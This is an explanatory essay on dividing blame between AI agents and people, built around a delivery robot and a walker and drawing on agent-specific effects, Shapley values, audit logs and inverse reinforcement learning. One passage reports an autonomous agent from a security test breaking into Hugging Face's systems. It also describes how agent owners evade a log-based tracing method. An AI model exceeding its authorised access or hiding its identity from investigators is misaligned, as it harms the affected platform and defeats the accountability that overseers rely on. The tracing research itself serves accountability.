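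Mishra and colleagues also show that a reward can backfire when only one party knows about it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets two years in jail if both betray. They remove the penalty for mutual cooperation but tell only Alice. Cooperation is now one of her two equilibrium choices, and if she picks between them at random while Bob still betrays her, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

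### Effects that pass through another agent

Researchers have also studied how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the system recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but would probably have lived had the system recommended treatment E. E might be the better treatment, or it might be so plainly wrong that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a different one.

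To separate these possibilities, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three hypothetical worlds:

- In the first, the system recommends E, and they note everything the clinician goes on to do.
- In the second, it recommends C. When they study a case that has already happened, this is simply what took place.
- In the third, it recommends C again and all its later actions are the same as in the second world, but the clinician acts as in the first.

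The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in the third world minus the outcome in the second. An older technique, the path-specific effect, compares only two worlds. Depending on how researchers set it up, it can miss the influence of a clinician who reacts only to the patient's condition, or give a positive effect even through a clinician who never overrides anything.

In the street example, suppose the walker can see the robot and takes the shortcut only when it is slow. The robot is fast, so she stays on the path and the harm is 2. Had the robot been slow, she would have taken the shortcut, and the harm would still have been 2. In the third world, the robot is fast but she takes the shortcut anyway, and the harm is 10. Slowing down therefore has a total effect of zero, but its walker-specific effect is 10 − 2 = 8 units of added harm.

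In a follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) show how these two figures are related. They prove that the total effect equals the part that passes through agents minus a second quantity, which is the loss or gain if the agents responded but the action had no other influence. In the street example, this second quantity is also 8, because slowing the robot reduces the harm from 10 to 2 once the walker is on the shortcut, so the total is 8 − 8 = 0. If she is instead held on the path, slowing the robot prevents only 2 units of harm. The 6-unit difference between these two direct effects is the harm that arises only when the robot is fast and the walker takes the shortcut.

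However, the third world is an awkward basis for blame, because in it the walker sees a fast robot coming and steps out as if it were slow, which her own policy rules out.

An agent-specific effect is also hard to calculate from data. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it is in general not identifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Two models can have the same causal graph and the same observed probabilities but different effects, and even experiments would not show which effect is correct.

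As a simpler example, suppose half of all walkers take the shortcut when the robot is slow, and half take it when the robot is fast. The same people may take it both times, regardless of the robot's speed. Or one half may cross only in front of slow robots, and the other half, who enjoy a dare, only in front of fast ones. The percentages are identical, but in the second case every walker responds to the robot's speed.

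To get a unique answer, the researchers assume noise monotonicity. Each variable depends on its known causes and on an unseen random factor, or noise. Under this assumption, the variable's possible values can be ordered so that more noise never produces a lower value, whatever values the known causes take. For the walkers, this means that the people most inclined to take the shortcut in front of a slow robot are also the most inclined to take it in front of a fast one, which rules out the second explanation. If every variable meets this condition, an action's effect in a recorded case is identifiable.

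Data cannot confirm the noise-monotonicity assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the observed probabilities of any such system, whichever order someone chooses for the values. But the choice can affect the estimates, which were often considerably less accurate when they deliberately used wrong orders in a simulation of six agents moving through a network. In their sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar results.

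In the sepsis simulation, the system chose one of eight treatments in each round, and the simulated clinician could replace its choice. Treatment succeeded if the patient survived for 20 rounds or recovered sooner. The researchers trained the system and the clinician on slightly different models of the disease so that they would sometimes disagree. A "trust level" controlled how often the clinician overrode the system. From failed runs, the researchers collected 9,197 alternative actions by the system or the clinician that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8.

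At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 per cent of the system's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so much of their apparent benefit could come from what they would have led the clinician to do. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust increased and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the system.

The follow-up analyses one failed treatment in more detail. If the clinician had overridden the system at the tenth step, the patient would have had an 82 per cent chance of survival. About 45.6 per cent of the override's effect passed through the later actions of the clinician and the system, and the other 54.4 per cent through the patient's condition. The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6 per cent between the clinician and the system.

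These results show that effects through another agent can be large, but the "clinician" was a program with the same goal as the AI system and a fixed policy that the researchers knew. It could respond to a different recommendation, but it could not lose confidence in the system after a run of bad advice, as a real clinician might. Every comparison was post-policy, in Hammond and colleagues' terms. The walker, by contrast, has different goals from the operator, and nobody has a copy of her policy.

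### Responsibility for other people's choices

It is not obvious that an AI system, or the company behind it, should answer for effects that depend on somebody's free choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue, with good reason, that separating these effects from others could lead to better-informed judgements about accountability. For example, it makes little sense to blame the system for not recommending treatment E if E would have helped only by alarming the clinician into taking over.

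This separation protects a careful operator on the street. Charging the operator for the 2 units of risk that a walker knowingly accepts in front of a slow robot would penalise it for making the street safe enough to cross. The operator could then reduce the charge to 0.8 by driving fast on 40 per cent of mornings. The people who stepped in front of Soni and Fox's vehicle to test its safety operator also seem more responsible for the resulting risk than the vehicle was.

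But an operator that never had to answer for other people's choices could escape responsibility for much of what it does. When the robot is fast, the walker chooses to stay on the path and loses the shortcut. The operator may be counting on this. Sequential Chicken works because pedestrians give way to a credible threat, and Mishra and colleagues describe a game in which one player raises its payoff from 2 to 3 by committing to a move in advance, because the commitment changes what the other player does. When a company selects a policy for its effect on other people's choices, those choices are part of its plan, and it seems that the company should answer for them.

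The accident is an even stronger case, because the robot's slow mornings had made the shortcut look safe, and the operator was much better placed than the walker to know that the robot would be fast that day.

What she knew seems a better guide than whether she had a choice. If she understood the risk and had a safe alternative, the operator has a good case for leaving out the harm she chose to risk. If the operator's conduct misled her, or left her only worse options than before, the effect on her choice should count against the operator. An agent-specific effect cannot make this distinction, since it measures how much of an outcome passed through a person, whether they were informed or deceived. Triantafyllou and colleagues say it is important to make sure the measure fits human intuitions and norms before anyone uses it in practice.

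## What can be said when people's actions are not recorded

Every calculation so far has used the fact that the walker took the shortcut. A delivery robot's log would probably show its speed, position and braking, but the walker keeps no log, and difference rewards, COMA and the Shapley value all require her action as well as the robot's. In a simulator, both actions are available because the program that runs the agents also stores their actions.

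An investigator who knows the robot's action but not the walker's gets two possible answers from each formula. The robot's difference reward is −8 if the walker was on the shortcut and −2 if she was on the path. COMA's score, for a robot that drives fast half the time, is −4 in the first case and −1 in the second. The Shapley value assigns the robot half of the harm in the first case (5 of 10 units) and all of it in the second (2 units).

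### Inferring the route from the injury

Suppose the log shows that the robot was fast, the hospital confirms the walker's injury, and nobody saw where she was. The injury is itself a clue, because a fast robot injures 10 in 100 walkers on the shortcut and only 2 in 100 on the path. How much it proves depends on *b*, the proportion of walkers who take the shortcut on mornings when the robot is fast. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an injured walker was on the shortcut is

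10*b* / (10*b* + 2(1 − *b*))

If 1,000 walkers each meet a fast robot and *b* is 20 per cent, 200 walkers are on the shortcut and 800 are on the path. The robot injures 20 walkers on the shortcut and 16 on the path, so 56 per cent of the 36 injured walkers were on the shortcut. The robot's share is half in those 20 cases and the whole in the other 16, which averages to 72 per cent.

| Walkers who take the shortcut | Probability that the injured walker did | Robot's expected share |
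|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 72% |
| 50% | 83% | 58% |

The robot's conduct and its log are identical in all three rows. The results differ because they depend on a base rate that is not in the log. Someone has to choose a source for that rate, which may differ between walkers in general, walkers at that hour and walkers who know this robot. The rate also changes as people adapt to the robot. If everyone knows the robot is fast, they keep to the path, *b* is zero and the robot's share is 100 per cent. If slow mornings have persuaded everyone that the shortcut is safe, *b* is close to one and the share is close to half. An operator could therefore lower its expected share by making the street look safer than it is.

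The operator can work out the missing rate from injury records only if the 2 and 10 per cent risks are already known, and nobody could have measured those risks without noting which route people took. A fast robot injures someone on 2 + 8*b* per cent of mornings, so 1,000 fast mornings would produce about 24, 36 or 60 injuries for the three rates in the table. Chance alone would typically move these totals by five to eight, so an operator who knew the risks could tell the rates apart, though only after the injuries had happened. An operator who did not know them could explain an injury rate of 3.6 per cent equally well by supposing that everybody kept to the path and that the path carried a risk of 3.6 per cent, in which case the robot's share would be 100 per cent instead of 72.

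There is precedent for averaging over what might have happened. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of blame as, roughly, its expected degree of responsibility given what an agent knows. Responsibility also comes in degrees in their account, so each person who votes for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one.

An expected share would suit an insurer, whose errors cancel out over many accidents. In any single accident it is certainly wrong, because the robot's true share is either 50 or 100 per cent, not 72. A civil court would more likely decide which route was more probable and treat it as fact. The shortcut is more probable whenever *b* is above one sixth. A one-point difference between two surveys of pedestrians, from 16 to 17 per cent, would therefore cut the robot's share from the whole harm to half.

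### When somebody is missing from the list

In that example the investigator knew there was a walker. Leaving somebody out causes a different problem, because the efficiency axiom requires the scores of those on the list to add up to the whole harm. If the list contains only the robot, its score for the accident is 10 instead of 5.

When someone who contributed to a harm is not identified, their share can shift to the others involved. In the junction example, the robot, the walker and the van driver together caused 12 units of harm, and the externality-free value assigned them 8, 2 and 2 units respectively. Suppose the driver leaves before anyone notes his number plate, and the investigator treats the van as part of the street. With the van always present, the robot alone causes 6 units, the walker alone causes none, and the two together cause 12. The robot's score is now ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 =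 9 and the walker's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, so each takes on one of the driver's 2 units.

An investigator who knows about the driver can add an "unknown driver" to the list, but must then guess what he did. If he caused some harm independently of the others, the investigator can also subtract it beforehand. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that subtracting the empty coalition's value from every entry leaves marginal contributions unchanged. Neither correction is possible without some sign that the driver was there.

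The missing share can also fall on the victim, who is the participant most likely to be identified because she needs medical care. If an unmarked robot hits the walker on the shortcut and drives off, she may be the only person on the list, and the efficiency axiom then assigns her all 10 units of her own injury.

People harmed by AI agents on the internet are already in a similar position. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that the evidence about a harmful agent is usually split between two parties. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose it was. The company that hosts the underlying language model has logs tied to customer accounts but cannot tell which session caused the harm.

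In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff used a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions to reconstruct the timeline in hours. Yet Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company still did not know which model had powered the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own and had come from a security test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Chocron and colleagues note that the agent's source was identified only when the two companies' investigations connected. Between 16 and 21 July, anyone dividing the harm among the identified parties could have assigned it only to Hugging Face.

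Chocron and colleagues propose a way to close this gap:

1. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it. This might be an invented reference code or an unusual combination of topic, tone and layout.
2. The agent passes the content to its language model, and the model's host logs it.
3. The authorised body tells the host what to look for and in which short period.
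4. The host searches its logs and finds the matching session and account.

When the agent's owner did not try to avoid detection, the host could recover every code that reached the model. Combinations of features were meant for owners who do try to avoid it. When the host planted five features and required four to match, it recovered 96.9 per cent of marked web pages, but 10.6 per cent of unmarked pages also matched. Requiring all five cut false matches to 2.0 per cent and recoveries to 86.3 per cent. In conversations, recovery fell from 96.4 to 19.2 per cent against an owner who knew the possible features and rewrote incoming messages to remove them.

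These are good results for tracing an agent that is still active and whose owner is merely careless. The method does not cover agents whose owners run the language model themselves instead of using a hosted one, and it cannot trace an agent that has already stopped, because the agent has to read something new. A false match would be worse than a gap in the list because it would add an innocent customer, so Chocron and colleagues want a review before anyone acts on a match.

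### Dividing blame when policies are uncertain

Triantafyllou and colleagues, in the 2021 paper that proposed the Blackstone requirement, deal with a milder kind of ignorance. Everybody is on the list, but nobody knows exactly how each agent behaves. The quantity to divide is the team's shortfall,

Δ = J(π\*) − J(πᵇ)

where J is the total reward the team can expect, with later rewards counting for less, π\* is the best possible joint policy and πᵇ is the one the agents actually follow. A coalition's value is the amount by which the team's reward would rise if the coalition's members switched to their best policies and everyone else carried on as before. The Shapley value then turns these amounts into a blame score βᵢ for each agent.

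This calculation divides the harm from people's habits over many mornings, whereas the earlier one divided a single injury. Suppose the robot is always fast, 20 per cent of walkers take the shortcut, and only harm counts. Harm then averages 3.6 units per morning, compared with none under the best joint policy. The robot's blame is 2 + 3*b*, or 2.6 units, and the walkers' is 5*b*, or 1 unit. The robot again has 72 per cent of the total.

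When the policies are uncertain, Triantafyllou and colleagues replace πᵇ with an uncertainty set, the set of all policies that might be the true one. It gives the possible probabilities of each action in each situation. These could come from a confidence interval. If an observer sees 10 of 50 walkers take the shortcut, the 95 per cent interval for *b* runs from about 11 to 33 per cent, and the set would contain every rate in that range.

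They then ask for two properties. Validity means that the blame scores never add up to more than the true shortfall. This protects only the group, since a valid estimate can still blame one agent for another's share. Blackstone consistency protects individuals by requiring that no agent's estimated score exceed the score it would have received if every agent's policy had been known.

The paper compares three ways of estimating the Shapley value:

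- **The point estimate** uses a single best guess at the policies as if it were the truth. It guarantees neither property.
- **The valid estimator** uses the joint policy in the set that would earn the team the most. The true policy is also in the set and so earns no more than this, which means that the estimated shortfall cannot exceed the true one.
- **The Blackstone-consistent estimator** searches the set separately for each agent and gives that agent the lowest score it finds. The search includes the true policy, so nobody can receive more than their true score.

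For the robot and the walker, the last two methods agree, because a more careful walker lowers both scores. The methods differ when one participant's care makes another's conduct matter more. Suppose a robot runs a red light on 90 per cent of mornings, and a cyclist independently does so on somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent. The cyclist's true rate is 60 per cent. A pedestrian on the crossing faces 10 units of harm if one or both of them run the light.

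| Estimate | Cyclist's assumed rate | Robot's blame | Cyclist's blame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policies | 60% | 6.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Point estimate | 50% | 6.75 | 2.75 | 9.5 |
| Valid | 20% | 8.1 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Blackstone-consistent | 80% for the robot's score, 20% for the cyclist's | 5.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

The valid estimator assumes the most careful cyclist. Its total is below 9.6, but it assigns the robot 1.8 units too many, because a robot that runs the light does more damage when nobody else would have run it. The Blackstone-consistent estimator makes the assumption most favourable to each party in turn. These assumptions require the cyclist to behave in two incompatible ways, and 3.1 of the 9.6 units are assigned to nobody.

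Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the estimators in two small simulated worlds. In one, two agents steered a single figure across a grid with dangerous squares. The first agent chose the moves, and the second could override them for a small penalty. In the other, four agents moved along a graph with an upper and a lower level. At each step, they gained a point if two agents were on each level and lost a point otherwise. The researchers knew the true policies and therefore the true scores. They set a maximum error, drew a random policy within that distance of the true one as the point estimate, and put every policy within the same distance of the estimate into the uncertainty set.

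The point estimate typically over-blamed an agent, and did so more as the uncertainty grew. The valid estimator assigned more blame in total than the consistent one but could still over-blame an individual. The consistent estimator never over-blamed anyone, as the proof guarantees, but the blame it assigned shrank as the uncertainty grew. Consistent versions of two other rules assigned no blame at all, even when the errors were small. One of these rules scores an agent by how much it alone could have improved the result, much as a difference reward does.

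Computing the consistent scores for the four agents took about 92 seconds, compared with 2 for the ordinary Shapley value. Even then, to keep the problem manageable, the researchers had to search a larger set than necessary, which preserves the guarantee but lowers the scores further.

### The cost of never over-blaming

A rule that gave everyone a score of zero would be Blackstone-consistent but would give an investigator no information. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that under-blaming can also encourage bad behaviour by lowering penalties.

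Blackstone was writing about criminal law, where an acquittal does not shift a loss onto someone else. If scores determine compensation, the walker must bear any part of her injury that the operator does not pay for, so resolving every doubt in the operator's favor harms the walker. A ten-to-one preference for under-blaming therefore seems hard to justify between two parties to a civil claim, though it makes much more sense for deciding whom to punish.

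The consistent estimator also favours parties that keep poor records. If the operator lost the log of the robot's speed, the uncertainty set would have to include a robot that always drives slowly, and the robot's score would fall to zero. A court can draw an adverse inference against a party that destroys evidence, but the estimator has no equivalent rule.

Its guarantee requires a known reward, a known model of the world (here, a correct harm table) and an uncertainty set that contains the true policy. An investigator may lack any of these. A street has no known reward, as the calculations with different totals showed. If an observer counted walkers only on market days and put *b* between 30 and 50 per cent when it was really 20, the "consistent" scores would be 2.9 for the robot and 1.5 for the walkers, both too high. A wider set is more likely to contain the true policy but leaves more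 of the harm unassigned.

The property also compares an estimate only with what the same rule would give under full knowledge, so it does not remove any unfairness in the Shapley value itself. For instance, the same paper's impossibility result holds even when every policy is known. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, 2022) examines the causes of particular outcomes rather than expected performance, which is closer to what an accident investigator needs. It also considers whether an agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility.

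### Would more logging solve the problem?

A camera on the robot that saved the last ten seconds before a collision would show whether the walker was on the path or the shortcut. The robot's share could then be set at 100 or 50 per cent without a base rate.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a much more ambitious system for teams of AI agents, in which every agent signs its messages and cites the messages it is acting on. A shared record stores the messages so that anyone can detect a forgery or deletion. After an accident, the system tests each possible cause by replaying the recorded events without it. If messages are missing, the system calculates an agent's responsibility for every way of filling the gaps that fits the surviving evidence, and reports the lowest and highest results.

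Applying this approach to Shapley shares would put the robot's share between 50 and 100 per cent and the walker's between 0 and 50. A Blackstone-consistent estimator would assign the lower ends. Reporting the upper ends as well is an improvement, because readers can see how far the missing evidence might raise each share. Du and Chen also prove that deleting messages can widen the interval of an agent whose own messages are all verified, but can never raise its lower end. The system flags the gap and links it to an author, so destroying evidence does not fully clear an agent.

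But pedestrians do not sign records of their actions. The guarantees require all influence between agents to pass through the recorded channel, and Du and Chen state that an auditor who works from records cannot see anything outside it, such as a change in the shared surroundings. A pedestrian who steps out because she sees a robot slowing down is responding to such a change. Exact checks also require components that the auditor can run again, which rules out people. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a different method, which builds traces of authorship into the text that agents generate so that an auditor can recover them without a full log. This method also works only for agents whose designer controls how they produce their output.

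Even among AI agents, a long log may omit information needed to trace responsibility. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then retrieves sensitive data from an outside service. The log shows the second agent's request but not who gave it the task. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility.

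Good records do not always settle who was at fault, either. Du and Chen cite an earlier benchmark in which the best methods that used a language model as judge identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of failures and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent. Better judges would presumably raise these figures, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that some failures have several reasonable explanations, depending on which strategy one thinks was right. It therefore asks for a set of possible faulty steps, with a reason for each. Likewise, a perfect recording would support both an investigator who said the robot should have moved slowly and one who said the walker should have kept to the path.

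According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), better record-keeping can fix failures of attribution when the evidence is incomplete, or when it is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. It cannot fix them when the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions, because no single step was decisive and only the group as a whole can be said to have caused the harm. In the accident, 6 of the 10 units arise only from the combination of speed and shortcut. A camera would confirm those 6 units but would not show whom to attribute them to.

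Logging people also has a drawback that logging software does not. Nobody knows in advance which morning will end in an injury, so the robot has to film every morning. With 20 per cent of walkers on the shortcut, more than 96 per cent of recordings from fast mornings would show someone who came to no harm. Those people never agreed to take part and could refuse only by avoiding the street. The recordings would also belong to the operator, which is a party to any dispute. After the accident in Tallinn, the evidence that the robot had waited beside the road came from Starship's own telemetry.

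Chocron and colleagues faced a small version of the privacy problem themselves. They withheld all the raw conversation logs from one part of their study because a few contained personal information that they could not remove without distorting the data. Their protocol also limits what it exposes. Agents do not have to reveal their owners continuously, the search stays inside the company that already holds the logs, and only authorised bodies can request a search, for a short period and with a record of the request. Similar rules could apply to a street camera. It would overwrite its footage every few seconds unless there was a collision, and any saved footage would go to an independent investigator.

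Measuring base rates is even less intrusive, because an observer can count walkers without identifying them. If 10 of 50 walkers take the shortcut, the consistent estimator assigns about 2.9 of the 3.6 units of harm per morning. If 100 of 500 do, the interval for the share on the shortcut narrows to between 17 and 24 per cent, and the assigned total rises to about 3.3 units. The count would have to come from mornings when people had similar beliefs about the robot.

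A brief recording and an anonymous count would supply most of the data the formulas need about the walker's actions. They would not show whether she had seen the robot move slowly on other mornings and reasonably expected it to do so again, which matters more in deciding whether she should bear part of the loss. Establishing that from records would take weeks of footage of where she went and what she looked at. Asking her would be easier and much less intrusive, though she has a stake in the answer.

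## What can be said when people's preferences are unknown

A complete film of the walker's mornings would show where she went, but not how much the shortcut was worth to her. The calculations so far used a value of 4 units. Suppose now that this value is unknown, and let *b* stand for it instead of for the share of walkers who take the shortcut.

The robot is fast every morning, and she knows this and keeps to the path. The path gives her −2, and the shortcut would have given her *b* − 10. Since she prefers the path, *b* − 10 must be less than −2, so *b* is below 8. We would learn nothing more about *b* by watching her make the same choice for another year.

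Her loss from the speeding depends on what she would have done if the robot had been slow. She could then have had 0 on the path or *b* − 2 on the shortcut. If *b* is below 2, she would have stayed on the path, so she loses 0 − (−2) = 2. If *b* is above 2, she would have taken the shortcut, so she loses (*b* − 2) − (−2) = *b*. Her loss is therefore the larger of 2 and *b*.

| Value of the shortcut (*b*) | Slow robot | Fast robot | Loss from speeding |
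|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | path, 0 | path, −2 | 2 |
| 4 | shortcut, 2 | path, −2 | 4 |
| 7 | shortcut, 5 | path, −2 | 7 |

All three walkers behave identically in front of a fast robot, so the observation fits any loss from 2 to 8 units. If the investigator had also seen her take the shortcut in front of a slow robot, *b* would have to be above 2, but the loss could still be anywhere from 2 to 8. Only seeing her keep to the path in front of a slow robot would determine the loss, which would be 2 units.

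### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys inverse reinforcement learning together with dynamic discrete choice, a closely related method from economics. Both can work very well. Researchers using Google Maps data inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists inferred what Danish car owners wanted under a high tax on new cars, then estimated how much better off people would be under taxes that Denmark had never tried. An investigator on the street wants the same kind of estimate for a slow robot that the walker has never encountered.

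In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so some ambiguity about what a person wants is probably irreducible. This does little harm when the aim is to imitate someone, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to learn their preferences.

The rewards that fit the evidence make up the feasible set, which for the walker contains every *b* below 8. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) says that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true one. It proposes choosing the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. For the walker's loss, that is the midpoint of the interval, 5 units, with an error of up to 3. An investigator who reported both numbers would at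 least show how much uncertainty the evidence leaves.

The interval also depends on the assumption that she picks whichever route is better for her. Skalse and Abate call this kind of assumption a behavioural model, and argue that any usable model will be wrong to some extent because the link between what people want and what they do is so complicated. In most models, for instance, people are neutral about risk, but many real people are not. If fear of a fast robot makes the walker treat a 10 per cent risk on the shortcut as 20 per cent, she keeps to the path whenever *b* is below 18, and her loss could be anywhere from 2 to 18.

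A popular alternative allows for some randomness. A "Boltzmann-rational" person chooses better actions more often, by an amount that depends on how much better they are. In front of a fast robot, she would take the shortcut with probability

1 / (1 + e^((8 − *b*)/*T*))

where *T* sets how noisy her choices are. Suppose she takes it on one fast morning in five. Then (8 − *b*)/*T* is about 1.39, which makes *b* about 6.6 if *T* is 1 and about 3.8 if *T* is 3. The model gives a single figure, but only after somebody has guessed *T*. Watching her with a slow robot as well would help. If she then takes the shortcut nine times in ten, (*b* − 2)/*T* is about 2.2, and the two equations together give a *T* of about 1.7 and a *b* of about 5.7.

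Her loss still depends on where the randomness comes from. Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute it to reasons the person can see and the observer cannot. Perhaps she was late for work on the mornings when she crossed. If she had reasons like that, her average loss from the speeding is 5.5 units a morning. If she made mistakes on those mornings, it is 5.8. The averages are close, but after an accident it would matter whether she had crossed for an urgent reason or by mistake.

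A walker who is still getting used to the robot reveals even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who learn as they go, and assumes only that in the long run they do about as well as if they had known the best choice from the start. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a person prefers in each situation. For the walker, the observer can again infer only that *b* is below 8.

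We also don't know what she believed about the robot's speed. If *p* is her estimate of the probability that the robot is fast, she prefers the shortcut whenever *b* is above 2 + 6*p*. When she took it on the morning of the accident, she may have valued it at 3 and thought a fast robot unlikely, or valued it at 9 and known how fast the robot was. Her recorded action is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether she misjudged the danger or accepted it.

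### Why one robot policy reveals so little

A player's behaviour in a game is evidence only of what she prefers given what the others actually did. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together. An observer who sees them do so learns that neither would have preferred to hunt hare while the other hunted stag. The table shows one set of true payoffs and two other sets that fit this observation equally well.

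| Payoffs | Both hunt stag | One of each (stag hunter, hare hunter) | Both hunt hare | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | both stag; both hare |
| First inference | 2 | 0, 0 | −1 | both stag |
| Second inference | 2 | −1, 2 | −10 | both stag; one of each |

The first inference omits an equilibrium of the real game, and the second adds a new kind in which the hunters choose different actions. An AI system trained on such rewards could settle on behaviour that makes no sense in the real game. An observer may not even be able to tell whether two players are cooperating or competing, which anyone would want to know before applying a method designed for teams.

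Likewise, if the robot is always fast, the walker's choices provide no evidence about her payoffs when it is slow. The upper limit of 8 on her loss comes from knowing the harm table and assuming that the shortcut is worth the same to her at either speed. If she could bring her small son that way when the robot was slow, the shortcut might be worth far more to her then, and her choices in front of a fast robot would put no upper limit on her loss.

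Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for randomness so that every player takes every action some of the time. The regularised games have a unique equilibrium, and an observer can infer from the frequencies of actions how strongly players prefer one action to another. In their example, one hunter goes after stag 78 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. If the observer knows how noisy each hunter is and that their payoffs are symmetric, the two frequencies give two equations. Solving them gives stag an advantage of 3 when the other hunter chooses stag, and hare an advantage of 1 when the other chooses hare. These differences match the true payoffs in the table and rule out both false inferences.

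In general, however, this method recovers only an average over the other player's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that it can recover the full reward, up to a constant, if the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the first player's action and a part that depends on the second's. The street example does not meet this condition, because speed and the shortcut together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) finds that the true reward may not be unique in competitive games with this kind of randomness, so it constructs the whole set of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate.

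*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, October 2026) considers a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds, as the operator and the walker do. It proposes the more modest goal of estimating the follower's reward well enough to predict her responses, rather than learning it exactly. The policy that looks best under the estimate should then be nearly the best in reality.

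Even this can be impossible if the leader never changes its policy. The proof uses two games in which the leader chooses its first action with probability *q* and wants the follower to choose her own first action. In one game, the follower's first action is better for her than her second by *q* − *r*, where *r* is the probability the leader has used so far. In the other, it is worse by the same amount. While *q* equals *r*, she is indifferent in both games and picks each action half the time, so no amount of data can distinguish the games. But the leader should raise *q* to 1 in the first game and lower it to 0 in the second, and any single choice of *q* falls short of the best result by a fixed amount in at least one game.

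The same problem arises in the street example. A walker who values the shortcut at 3 and one who values it at 7 both keep to the path when the robot is always fast. If the operator then cuts fast mornings to 40 per cent, the first walker stays on the path and the average harm is 0.8, but the second starts taking the shortcut and the average harm is 5.2.

To solve this, Bergerault and colleagues have the leader vary its policy, choosing at each step the one whose response will be most informative. The remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations. No method can do much better in the worst case. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, their algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative tested, including some that learned from the behaviour of players already at equilibrium.

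An operator could use this approach to measure *b*. When the robot is fast on a known share *f* of mornings, the walker takes the shortcut only if *b* is above 2 + 6*f*. If she stays on the path when *f* is one half, *b* is below 5. If she takes the shortcut when *f* is one quarter, *b* is above 3.5. The second test doubles her risk of injury, from 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with a robot that is always fast. She is better off by her own reckoning, because she can use the shortcut again, but unlike poachers in a simulation she can be hurt, and she never agreed to help measure anything.

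### Why predicting choices is not enough to measure a loss

If *b* is the only unknown, predicting the walker's response to every possible *f* is enough to find her loss. The share at which she switches to the path gives *b*, which determines her loss. If she never takes the shortcut, *b* is at most 2 and her loss is 2.

Now suppose that a fast robot also frightens her, which lowers her payoff by 5 units a morning whether she takes the path or the shortcut. Because the loss is the same on both routes, she behaves exactly like a walker who is not afraid, for every value of *f*. But when *b* is 4, the speeding lowers her payoff by 9 units instead of 4.

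So an estimate can predict all her choices perfectly and still miss more than half of what she loses. Bergerault and colleagues' method suits a leader that wants only to anticipate responses, since that leader can safely ignore anything that doesn't alter them, but a court that wants to compensate her can't ignore those things. The 2-to-8 interval covers only the loss that her choices could reveal, and any noise, fear or humiliation that she suffers whichever route she takes would add to it.

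### Taking unknown preferences into account in advance

A designer may not need to know exactly what someone wants in order to treat her well. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the AI agent a probability distribution over what other people might want, and reward it for leaving the world in a state that suits them. When the agent's task ends in state s′, its reward is

r′ = α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

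The agent's ordinary reward is r₁, α₁ and α₂ are its caring coefficients for itself and for others, and γ discounts later rewards. Each value function V gives the total future reward that someone with particular goals could expect from s′, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The sum is therefore other people's expected welfare. At earlier steps, the agent receives only α₁r₁.

In the street example, suppose that *b* is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 7, that the walker knows the robot's speed, and that both coefficients and γ are 1. With a slow robot, her value is 0, 2 or 5, which averages 2.33. With a fast robot, her value is always −2 and the operator gains 3, for a total of 1. The robot should therefore drive slowly, even though nobody knows which kind of walker it will meet.

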